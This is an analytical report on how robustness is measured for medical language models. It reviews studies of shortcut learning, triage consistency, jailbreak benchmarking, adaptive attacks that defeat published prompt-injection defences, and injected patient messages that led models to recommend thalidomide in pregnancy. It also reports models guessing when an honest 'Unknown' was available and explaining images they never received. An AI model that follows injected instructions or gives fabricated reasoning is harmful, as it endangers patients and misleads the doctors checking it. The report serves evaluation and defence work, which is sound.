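A hospital could combine these methods by setting gates for the failures it cannot accept, such as low sensitivity under attack in any large patient group, ranking the remaining models by a sum, and publishing the full profile so that others can check the decision. The gates should include a minimum for performance on unaltered patient data, which neither the SPS nor RISED requires.

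Unlike the interval in RISED, the interval for a gate on robust accuracy needs to run from the proven accuracy to the accuracy under attack. Suppose the hospital requires 75%. Ignoring sampling error, a model that scores 72% under attack fails, and a model with a proven accuracy of 77% passes. If 75% falls between a model's two figures, the verdict is inconclusive, and the tester needs a stronger attack or a tighter proof, because testing more patients will not settle it.

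## Fixed stress tests for medical language models

A hospital that sets a minimum for robust accuracy must first state which changes to the input a model has to withstand. For scans and blood results, it can limit the size of the change. Medical language models read text, and the size of a change to text is a poor guide to whether the correct answer stays the same. Changing "denies chest pain" to "reports chest pain" alters one word and may turn a routine appointment into an emergency. Deleting the decimal point from "2.5 mg" multiplies a dose by ten. Rewriting a whole note in plain English can change almost every word without affecting the diagnosis, so any limit loose enough to allow the rewrite also allows the other two edits.

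A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a tester could shift those numbers slightly, as PGD does with pixel values. But the shifted numbers usually don't match any real token, so nobody could type the resulting input.

In a fixed stress test, testers prepare all the altered questions in advance and give the same set to every model. They can sort the changes by their effect on the correct answer.

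| Kind of change | Example | What a sound model does |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-preserving | Shuffle the options in a multiple-choice question | Gives the same answer |
| Removal of needed information | Delete the X-ray from a question about it | Declines to answer, or does no better than guessing if it has to choose |
| Answer-altering | Replace the X-ray with one that shows another disease | Gives the new correct answer |

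Robust accuracy applies only to changes that preserve the correct answer. The share of questions that a model gets right in every prepared version is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a tester who adapts each prompt to the model's replies may find more errors. A model that had memorised the answers to published questions might get every shuffled version right. The other two kinds of test can expose this fault, because the model would still answer when the X-ray was missing and would keep its old answer when the X-ray changed.

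### Questions answered without the image

Memorising answers is a form of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that predicts the right answer instead of using the skill the question is meant to test. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers "pneumonia" without interpreting the X-ray, because a productive cough and fever often appear beside that word in its training data.

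The Microsoft Research team tested six models on multiple-choice questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The figures given here come from the preprint and may differ from the published ones, since Topol (2026) lists Claude 3.5 among the models tested and the preprint does not include it.

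The first test removed the images from 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 JAMA questions. The second used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The table shows percentage accuracy with and without images for five of the six models. The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly even with the images.

| Model | NEJM, with | NEJM, without | JAMA, with | JAMA, without | Image needed, with | Image needed, without |
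|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

The JAMA results mostly reflect the benchmark, because clinicians who rated it for Gu and colleagues judged that most of its questions could be answered from the text alone. Answering those questions without the image is therefore not a fault in a model, but a high JAMA score is not evidence that a model can read scans.

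The results on the 175 selected questions are harder to explain this way. GPT-5 got 66 right without the image, whereas guessing among five options would give about 35. A model that knew the answers to 22% of the questions and guessed the rest would, on average, get the same score as GPT-5.

In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced between one and four of the wrong options with options from other questions. When all four were replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20.0%, exactly chance, and the other models that had beaten chance fell to between 17% and 20%. If GPT-5 had been using clues in the case description, or had linked its wording to the answer, it should have found the right option more easily among irrelevant ones. GPT-5 was therefore probably inferring the answer from the original set of options. It may have recognised the set from its training data, since many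 of the questions are public, or it may have learned that question writers choose wrong options to resemble the right one.

It is less clear whether the models should have declined to answer, because every prompt told them to reply only with one of the options, so a model that guessed was following instructions. GPT-4o often refused anyway, which was arguably the best response to a missing image, but it came last because the scoring counted refusals as errors. Testers should report refusals separately from wrong answers.

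In one variant, Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which was the sensible choice without the image but was still scored as wrong. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. If it had chosen "Unknown" whenever it would otherwise have guessed, its accuracy would have dropped to about 22%. It evidently kept guessing, now mostly among four options instead of five. This is better evidence of a fault in the model than its above-chance score, because an honest answer was available. Gu and colleagues write that accuracy rose for all the models, but o3's fell from 37.7% to 34.3%.

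### Shuffled options and swapped images

Shuffling the options doesn't change the correct answer, and it did little harm when the image was present. On the 175 questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 67.4% to 70.3% and o3's from 61.7% to 64.0%. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, and o4-mini's fell by 3.4 points. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0% and o3's from 37.7% to 31.4%, while o4-mini's did not change.

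Gu and colleagues attribute the falls to reliance on the position of the options and suggest that the rises may be random variation. But GPT-5 lost ten questions without the image and gained eight with it, and changes so similar in size do not justify such different explanations. Testers should also count the questions whose answer changed rather than compare totals. A model that gains eight questions overall may have lost 15 and gained 23, which would mean that the order of the options matters a great deal.

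For the answer-altering test, the team replaced the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that matched an originally wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, o3's from 76.7% to 52.5% and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-4o rose from 36.7% to 41.7%, a difference of only two questions.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned links between images and answers instead of interpreting the images. The scores only partly support this. A model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, but GPT-5 gave the answer that fit the new image about half the time. Its errors could have come from repeating the old answer, which would suggest a shortcut, or from misreading a less typical image. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have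 been harder to read. Counting how many wrong answers matched the old answer, or giving the altered questions to clinicians, would help separate the two explanations.

In a sixth test, the researchers examined the models' explanations. Some described findings in images the model had never received, and others gave faulty reasons for a correct answer. A doctor who checks a model's answer by reading its explanation could be misled by such errors. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on about 100 questions for every model except o4-mini, which gained two to five points.

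The preprint also averages the first five tests into a robustness score. A model loses marks on the first test if its accuracy drops when the image is removed, and on the second if its accuracy without the image is too high. The score is flawed because a model that made no use of the images would get full marks on the first test, and the average would not show why.

The preprint tested models from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The leak in the benchmark will probably remain a problem for longer, because any new model may have trained on the same public questions. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which tested ten models on low back pain, found a similar gap between text and images. The models answered 88.4% of the text questions correctly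 but diagnosed poorly from images alone. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on clinical benchmarks, argues that developers should use benchmarks to find promising models but never to justify deploying them, since some systems with strong benchmark results have failed in practice and others with modest results have helped patients.

### The ChatGPT Health triage study

Multiple-choice exam questions are also far from what most people ask a chatbot. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer product on the practical task of judging how urgently a patient needs care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and the team collected its main results between 9 and 11 January.

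They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. Each of the 60 resulting vignettes then appeared in 16 variants, covering every combination of four factors:

- The patient was Black or white.
- The patient was a man or a woman.
- The message did or did not include an anchoring statement, such as a friend's opinion that the problem was nothing serious.
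- The message did or did not mention an obstacle to care, such as a lack of transport.

Because the design is factorial, the other factors are balanced between the 480 responses to messages with an anchoring statement and the 480 to messages without one. The researchers can therefore compare these two groups to measure the effect of anchoring, and they can use the same 960 responses for the other three comparisons.

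ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department immediately. Three physicians set the correct level for each vignette. They accepted two neighbouring levels for half of the vignettes, which the researchers called edge cases.

Where only one level was correct, accuracy was 93.0% for B and 76.9% for C, but 35.2% for A and 48.4% for D. In 33 of the 64 emergency responses (51.6%), ChatGPT Health chose too low a level, a result that drew wide press coverage. Healthcare Brew (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that people will use it for triage despite the disclaimer.

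Those 64 responses cover only two illnesses. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement gives the number of responses that sent the patient to the emergency department.

| Emergency | With findings | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 3 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 11 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 |

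Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of people with diabetes. The team added the four emergencies in the last row after peer review. Including them lowers the under-triage rate from 51.6% to 17.2% (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real use, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' peer-review file, a reviewer objected that variants which hardly affect the output do not amount to 960 separate tests. The statistical analysis allowed for this overlap but could not increase the number of illnesses tested.

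The variants are still useful for measuring consistency. ChatGPT Health got only one of the four original emergency vignettes right in all 16 variants, so its robust accuracy was at most 25%, compared with an average accuracy of 48.4%. Some of the inconsistency may be random, since the researchers ran each variant only once and a chatbot can give different answers to the same message.

Of the four factors, only anchoring had a significant effect. In edge cases, it raised the share of responses with a changed triage level from 3.3% to 13.3%, but 30 of the 32 changed responses stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. The data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

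A more worrying failure involved a banner that directs users to a suicide crisis line. For one patient who had described suicidal thoughts and a possible method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses to the version without laboratory results. It appeared in none of the 16 responses to the version with normal results, even though normal results do not reduce the danger. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, ten of the 14 vignettes never triggered the banner.

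Ramaswamy and colleagues also write that the banner appeared more often for patients who had not identified a method. The evidence for this is weak. By the supplement's classification, the banner appeared in 25 of 128 responses (20%) when the patient had not identified a method and in 16 of 96 (17%) when the patient had. Nearly all of the responses with the banner came from two scenarios.

### How the answer format changes the result

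In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) questioned the study's prompt. Unlike most messages people send a chatbot, the prompt required the model to answer with a single letter, use only the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally ask a question first.

The team gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the wording and the form of the answer. The patient-style wording kept all the facts, and a physician checked it. Two language models converted free-text answers into letters.

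| Wording | Answer | Within the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than six points, but under-triage on the four emergency vignettes ranged from 16.7% to 50.0%. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage received a C. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. This advice was scored in the same category as telling the patient to see a doctor within 48 hours. A patient who followed it would probably get care much sooner, so the 50.0% rate overstates the danger.

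Free text can also produce better scores. In an earlier experiment with the team's own asthma vignette, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, and recommended it in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to 25 of 25, while two Claude models scored 25 of 25 in both formats. The team first concluded that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but withdrew that as a general claim after the larger experiment.

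The correct answer for asthma is also disputed. Ramaswamy and colleagues regard the case as impending respiratory failure that no experienced clinician would delay treating. The physician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 original errors, so the headline rate depends heavily on this judgement.

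The reply does not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which the team could not test because it was unavailable in their region. With the original prompt, the six other models recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient with laboratory results in all 12 runs, whereas ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of its 16 variants. The format was the same, so it cannot explain the difference. The reason may be that ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller and older model.

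Newer models still miss some urgent respiratory cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged high-risk cases in 8% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Each percentage is based on 50 responses. The cases and scoring differ from those in the ChatGPT Health study, so the results do not show how much triage has improved since January 2026.

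In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' experiment, about 60% of the free-text responses to patient-style messages made the advice depend on information the model did not yet have, and 37% included a question for the patient. A test that ends after one response cannot measure how the model would use the patient's answer. The team proposes conversations in which the patient's answers are scripted in advance, which would keep the test the same for every model. The script would need an answer to each question that might reasonably come up, including one for patients who have no glucose meter at home.

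## Adaptive attacks on medical language models

In an adaptive attack, the tester reads each of the model's replies and uses it to choose the next message, whereas a fixed stress test uses inputs chosen in advance. Researchers broke defended image classifiers in a similar way, by studying each defence. Red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail, is often adaptive.

Testers of language models distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to fulfill a request that the developer meant it to refuse, for instance by presenting the request as fiction. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* separates direct prompt injection, where the planted instruction is in the user's message, from indirect prompt injection, where it typically arrives in a document or web page that the model reads.

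Testers usually report an attack success rate for both kinds of attack. That rate depends on how many attempts they allow, how freely they adapt those attempts, who judges the replies and which cases they start from.

### The number of attempts

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model. It refused all 50 when they sent each request once. When they sent each one 100 times, every request produced at least one reply without a standard refusal phrase, so the success rate by that criterion was 100%. The replies varied because Llama 2's word selection was partly random.

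Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^K .$$

If each attack attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.01$, 90 attempts give a 60% chance of at least one success. If harmless rewording produces an error 20% of the time, five independent rewordings produce at least one error 67% of the time.

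The formula assumes that every question is equally easy to break. If a fifth of the questions break on every attempt and the rest never break, the average success rate per attempt is also 20%, but five attempts break only 20% of the questions. If attempts are independent and the average rate is 20%, five attempts will break between 20% and 67% of the questions. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than that. To measure how much adapting adds, a tester also has to run non-adaptive attempts with the same budget.

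Giving attacks different numbers of responses can reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Vicuna, another open model. Repeated rewriting succeeded on 64% of the requests and a science-fiction framing on 32%, but rewriting could use up to 25 responses per request and the framing only one. When both could use five, the success rate of rewriting was 50 percentage points lower than that of the framing. For that comparison, the team had also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

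In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken such comparisons to a clinical trial that measures three-year survival on one treatment against two-year survival on another. Enrolling more patients would make both estimates more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

### Judges and starting cases

Free-text replies can't be checked against an answer key, so a person or a program has to judge whether the attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues compared several automated judges. One was keyword matching, which counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. By this measure, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic was the most effective of eight attacks, with a success rate of 96.0% over three models. Another judge was a language model that also rated how specific and convincing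 each reply was. Under this judge, the same attack had a success rate of 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. The team read 50 of the final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

The choice of judge also mattered for the requests that the team sent 100 times to Llama 2. The success rate was 50% with the stricter judge and 100% with the other. Either figure could be wrong, because nobody had labelled the replies by hand.

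False positives, harmless replies that a judge counts as successful attacks, accumulate over attempts as real successes do. If a judge independently misflags 2% of harmless replies, a model that gives 100 harmless replies to each request will appear to fail on 87% of requests. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports judges' false positive rates for this reason. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest uncorrected rate had the lowest corrected rate.

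The starting cases determine how much of the success rate can be attributed to the attack. Vicuna complied with 24% of Nguyen and colleagues' requests without any attack and 32% with the science-fiction framing, a difference of only eight percentage points. Some testers avoid this problem by starting from cases that the model handled correctly. But a single correct answer may be a lucky guess, and the model may then answer wrongly after any change to the question.

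### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, often after replaying a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

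In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the model's replies, and uses the most promising prompts to produce the next batch. In some versions, a second language model writes the prompts and learns from the scores. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

One defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model to ignore injected instructions. Attacks against it succeeded 2% of the time with a standard set of fixed injections and 96% of the time with an adaptive search. For two other defences, which change the prompt to emphasise the user's real task, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Filters that scan for injections did little better, although one, PIGuard, held the success rate to 71%. MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, allowed 76% of attacks from a search given no information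 about the defence and 95% from one given information about how it worked.

On a selected set of tasks, human attackers together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Nasr and colleagues take this as a reason to keep using human testers. But the comparison does not separate skill from the number of attempts, because a task counts as broken if any one of hundreds of people breaks it.

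Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit the attackers' computing power, so their results show that attackers can break these defences but not how much computing power they need. They concede that filters still stop unsophisticated attackers. They also checked their successful attacks by hand, because an attack that works on the model can also cause an automated judge to score it wrongly. None of the defences was specific to medicine, but a hospital should be just as suspicious of a vendor's near-zero attack success rate if it was measured on a fixed list of attacks.

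### An automated attacker for exam questions

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) applies adaptive testing to medical knowledge. It covers 16 models from 2024 and 2025, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two models with extra medical training. The study appeared in *Nature Health* in July 2026, according to *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), a summary from MCML, the Munich research centre where several of the researchers work.

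The questions came from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each model, the team took 100 questions that the model had answered correctly. OpenAI's o3 then acted as the attacker and could choose among six kinds of change. The table includes Pan and colleagues' rating of how likely each change is in real use.

| Change | Effect on the correct answer | Plausibility |
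|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | Its text becomes "None of the options are correct" | Low |
| Question inversion | All the originally wrong options become correct | Low |
| Choice expansion | None, but the options roughly double to eight or nine | Low |
| Narrative distraction, such as a remark about a relative | None | Medium |
| Cognitive bait, such as a colleague's support for a wrong option | None | High |
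| Physiological impossibility, such as a creatinine of 420 mg/dL | A new option, that the text contains false information, becomes correct | High |

The attacker had up to five rounds per question. It normally began with one or two changes at a time and could combine more in the last two rounds. Each round started from the original question, and the attack stopped at the model's first wrong answer.

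The median model ended up giving a wrong answer to 94% of the questions it had initially answered correctly. The differences between models in the study's supplement imply a mean of about 91%. The most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions, and o3 failed on 77%. Llama 4 Scout, Gemma 3 and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 failed on all 100. Most models failed within three rounds on average.

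Pan and colleagues repeated the whole attack three times on three of the models. The failure rate for o3 averaged 77.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the result is reproducible. Harder questions or extra attempts can still account for most of a repeatable attack's success.

### What the 94% measures

Three of the six changes replace the correct answer, so failures under them don't measure robust accuracy. A model that gives the right diagnosis despite an absurd laboratory value fails, because the test requires it to report the value. Spotting such an entry is useful, since a typing error in a record can lead to a wrong dose, but it is a different skill from keeping a correct diagnosis.

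Before making any of the six changes, Pan and colleagues told the models that more than one option could be correct. That instruction alone lowered the median score from 86% to 80% and cut the scores of Llama 4 Scout, Gemma 3 and MedGemma by more than 35%. These three models later failed on 99 or 100 of their 100 questions. More than a third of those failures could have come from the instruction rather than the attack.

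Question inversion was the most effective single change, with an average failure rate of 60%. An inverted question asks, for example, which treatments are not the best one, and the model must list every such option to be marked correct. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 failed because it named only three of the four options that were not the most likely cause of a patient's flank pain. A model that judges each of five options correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get the whole list right only 59% of the time. Pan and colleagues interpret the failures as a sign of superficial pattern matching, but the added difficulty of listing every option would cause many of them anyway. Giving the inverted questions to physicians would show how much harder they are.

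Repeated attempts can account for the rest of the gap. Three independent attempts, each with a 60% chance of success, would succeed at least once 94% of the time without any adaptation. Real attempts on the same question are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the headline result needs a control for repeated attempts. The methods for the MedQA test include neither repeats of the unchanged question nor a set of harmless rewordings. Narrative distraction is the closest to a harmless rewording, but some of its irrelevant sentences hint at a wrong option. Repeating an unchanged question would reveal little, because the team set nearly all the models to minimise randomness. A better control would be five harmless rewordings of each question, under the same multi-answer instruction. This would be cheap to add, since the attack costs about $8 to $12 per model.

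Faulty questions add a smaller error. Two physicians checked 100 examples of each of three changes and judged 96% of the inversions, 97% of the impossible values and 86% of the expanded lists valid. An attacker that keeps trying until the model errs will tend to find faulty questions, so they may be more common among successful attacks than in the sample.

The results support a narrower claim, that an automated attacker given five tries and allowed to change the task can find a version of almost any exam question that a 2025 model gets wrong. That is good evidence against treating a high MedQA score as proof of reliability, but it doesn't imply that 94% of correct answers would fail if a patient described the same case differently. The failure rates for narrative distraction and cognitive bait, on a single attempt and under the original instruction, would better measure that risk. Pan and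 colleagues describe cognitive bait on MedQA as "highly effective" in their results and as ineffective in their discussion, so its contribution is unclear.

### Open-ended questions and the judges behind them

Pan and colleagues also attacked HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They used 192 cases and the six models that did best on them. The attacker picked a criterion that the model had met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and changed one thing in the conversation to make the model violate that criterion. Each model failed in more than 70% of cases, and the average was 76%.

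The attacker had one attempt per case, so the repeated-trial objection doesn't apply here. The changes were also more plausible, since the team used only distraction, bait and impossible values. Physicians judged 92% to 97% of the changes valid.

A control using harmless rewordings would still help, because free-text replies vary and even the best model earned only 42% of the available marks before the attack. If a harmless rewording made a model drop the same criterion in 30% of cases, the attack's contribution would be much smaller than 76%. The differences among the six models were not statistically significant, so the results don't support ranking them.

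GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply met the criterion. On 197 items, it agreed with the physicians' final verdict 95.9% of the time. An error rate of about 4% cannot explain failure rates above 70%. A judge from Anthropic's Claude family also agreed closely with GPT-4.1 (Cohen's kappa of 0.844, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The judges in other parts of the study were less accurate. In a test of whether models disclose patients' private information, GPT-4o, acting as the judge, agreed with physicians on 186 of 200 replies. A system for detecting false medical statements was right on 81.9% of 260 responses. When the team rebuilt that system with Claude models, its agreement with physicians fell from a kappa of 0.638 to 0.369. The measured rate of false statements therefore depends heavily on which models do the judging.

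In the privacy test, even without an attack, direct requests for text that would breach privacy law succeeded 86% of the time, and 67% of the time after an explicit reminder to obey the law. The MedQA test lacks baselines of this kind.

In a fourth test, the attacker tried to change clinical recommendations without changing the patient's illness. Misleading hints changed 81.1% of the recommendations. Edits to the patient's social identity, language or emotional tone changed 24.0%, 23.9% and 24.1% respectively. Because these different edits had such similar effects, almost any edit may change about a quarter of the recommendations. If so, the 24% would be evidence of inconsistency more than of bias against particular patients.

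### Prompt injection in conversations with patients

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one on each model three times with an injection and three times without one as a control.

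The injection appeared in the patient's message at the third of six turns. It used details of the case to promote an unsuitable product or cited fabricated research in favour of a dangerous drug. The model made the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn, the criterion for success, in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 controls (3.7%). The recommendation persisted at the sixth turn, after a question about safety, in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

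The 94.4% has a firmer basis than Pan and colleagues' 94% because the attacker had one attempt per conversation, the correct advice never changed, and the controls show that the models seldom made these errors without an attack. For opioids, though, 10 of 36 controls contained mildly inappropriate advice at the sixth turn.

The scenarios vary widely in danger. Half involve red ginseng (for a patient with diabetes, for example), while others involve thalidomide in pregnancy, which can cause severe birth defects. Lee and colleagues report success in 33 of 36 extremely dangerous cases. Their list has five such scenarios, or 45 conversations, so they appear to have swapped the figures for two levels of harm. The corrected result is 42 of 45, or 93.3%.

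In October 2025, the team tested a refined injection on three flagship models, using only the thalidomide scenario. The injection succeeded in five of five runs with GPT-5, five of five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the five control runs per model produced the recommendation. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 48% to 100% for this scenario and this injection. The follow-up shows that the safeguards of leading 2025 models could fail in a very dangerous case, but not how often they would fail across medicine or how newer models would perform.

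Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attacked runs. Lee and colleagues cite the later success against Claude 4.5 Sonnet as evidence that such resistance is limited. But both the model and the injection had changed, so the comparison doesn't show that a refined attack would have worked on Haiku.

The threat model also assumes a powerful attacker who can alter a patient's messages on their way to the model, for instance through a malicious browser extension. Someone with that much control might instead change the reply the patient sees, and no improvement to the model would prevent that. Injection through a web page or medical record, which the experiments did not test, is a better reason to worry about the model itself, because the attacker then controls only part of what the model reads.

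### Variance and minimum scores

In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 690 clinical scenarios. They work for John Snow Labs, which sells health-care AI. They altered scenarios by changing the wording, removing context or adding contradictions, but did not adapt the changes to each model's replies. Scores run from 0 to 1 and combine seven aspects of an answer. Feier and colleagues treat the variance and the lowest score as the main signs of clinical risk, because one dangerous answer can outweigh many good ones. The table covers six of the models.

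| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.050 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.051 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.070 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.068 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.091 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.208 | 0.00 |

The mean hides Claude Opus 4.1's complete failure on at least one scenario, and a hospital would want to read that answer. But the minimum is an unreliable way to rank models. It puts GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest model in the table, level with GPT-5 and well above Claude Opus 4.1. It also depends on luck. By the same formula as for repeated attempts, a model that fails completely on one scenario in 1,000 has about a 50% chance of doing so at least once in 690. Adding scenarios can lower the minimum but never raise it. The share of scenarios with a dangerous answer, reported with a confidence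 interval, would be a steadier measure.

The number of responses implies that each model answered each scenario once, so the standard deviation measures variation between scenarios, not whether a model answers the same question consistently. A model that always fails the same 5% of scenarios and a model that fails any scenario 5% of the time would look alike. A hospital could avoid using the first model for the scenarios it fails, but it couldn't predict the second model's errors. Asking each question several times would distinguish the two models.

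GPT-5 first assessed every answer, including its own. Human reviewers then checked 760 answers, about 10% of the total, including all those from high-risk scenarios. Most of their corrections involved topics such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions, where GPT-5 had given too much credit to sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step. A judge with this weakness inflates both the mean and the minimum wherever nobody checks its assessments.

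GPT-4o had a mean score of 0.948 in Feier and colleagues' test but failed on 89% of its questions in Pan and colleagues' test. Both results can be accurate because Feier and colleagues gave partial credit for one answer to each scenario, whereas Pan and colleagues started from correct answers and searched for an error.

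## What regulators and standards require to be measured

GPT-4o did well in one of these tests and badly in the other, so a law that requires robustness without specifying a test lets developers choose the one that suits them. The European Union has a law on attacks against clinical models and the United States has official guidance, but neither sets a robustness metric, a required attack or a pass mark.

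### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Article 15 contains the robustness rule (full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page). Its first paragraph requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. The other four paragraphs are more specific, but each leaves much unspecified.

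| Paragraph | Requirement | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The Commission encourages the development of benchmarks and measurement methods | Which ones, and by when |
| 3 | The instructions for use state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it | Any figure for robustness |
| 4 | The system is "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Which faults, and how resilient |
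| 5 | The system resists attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance | Which attacks, and how often they may succeed |

Paragraph 5 lists adversarial examples alongside data poisoning, model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality, and requires providers to take measures against them "where appropriate". These measures need not include any measurement. For example, a manufacturer could restrict who can upload images, or store a hash of each image at capture, without ever testing the model against an attack.

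Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity, and errors and faults under robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction between adversarial causes of failure and natural ones such as distribution shift. A manufacturer that tests its model only on noisy images and new scanners has therefore covered only part of Article 15.

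The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits medicine poorly, because the people with the clearest motive to attack a clinical model are often its authorised users, such as a clinic that alters its own photographs to justify surgery. The technician who poisons training data in Abtahi's scenarios is also an insider. A manufacturer could argue that paragraph 5 doesn't require protection against either.

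Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, lists how thoroughly to test robustness among the points that must be judged in context. It gives the maximum fine for non-compliance as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Manufacturers therefore risk a fine for failing to meet a requirement that has no numerical threshold.

### Medical devices and the 2028 deadline

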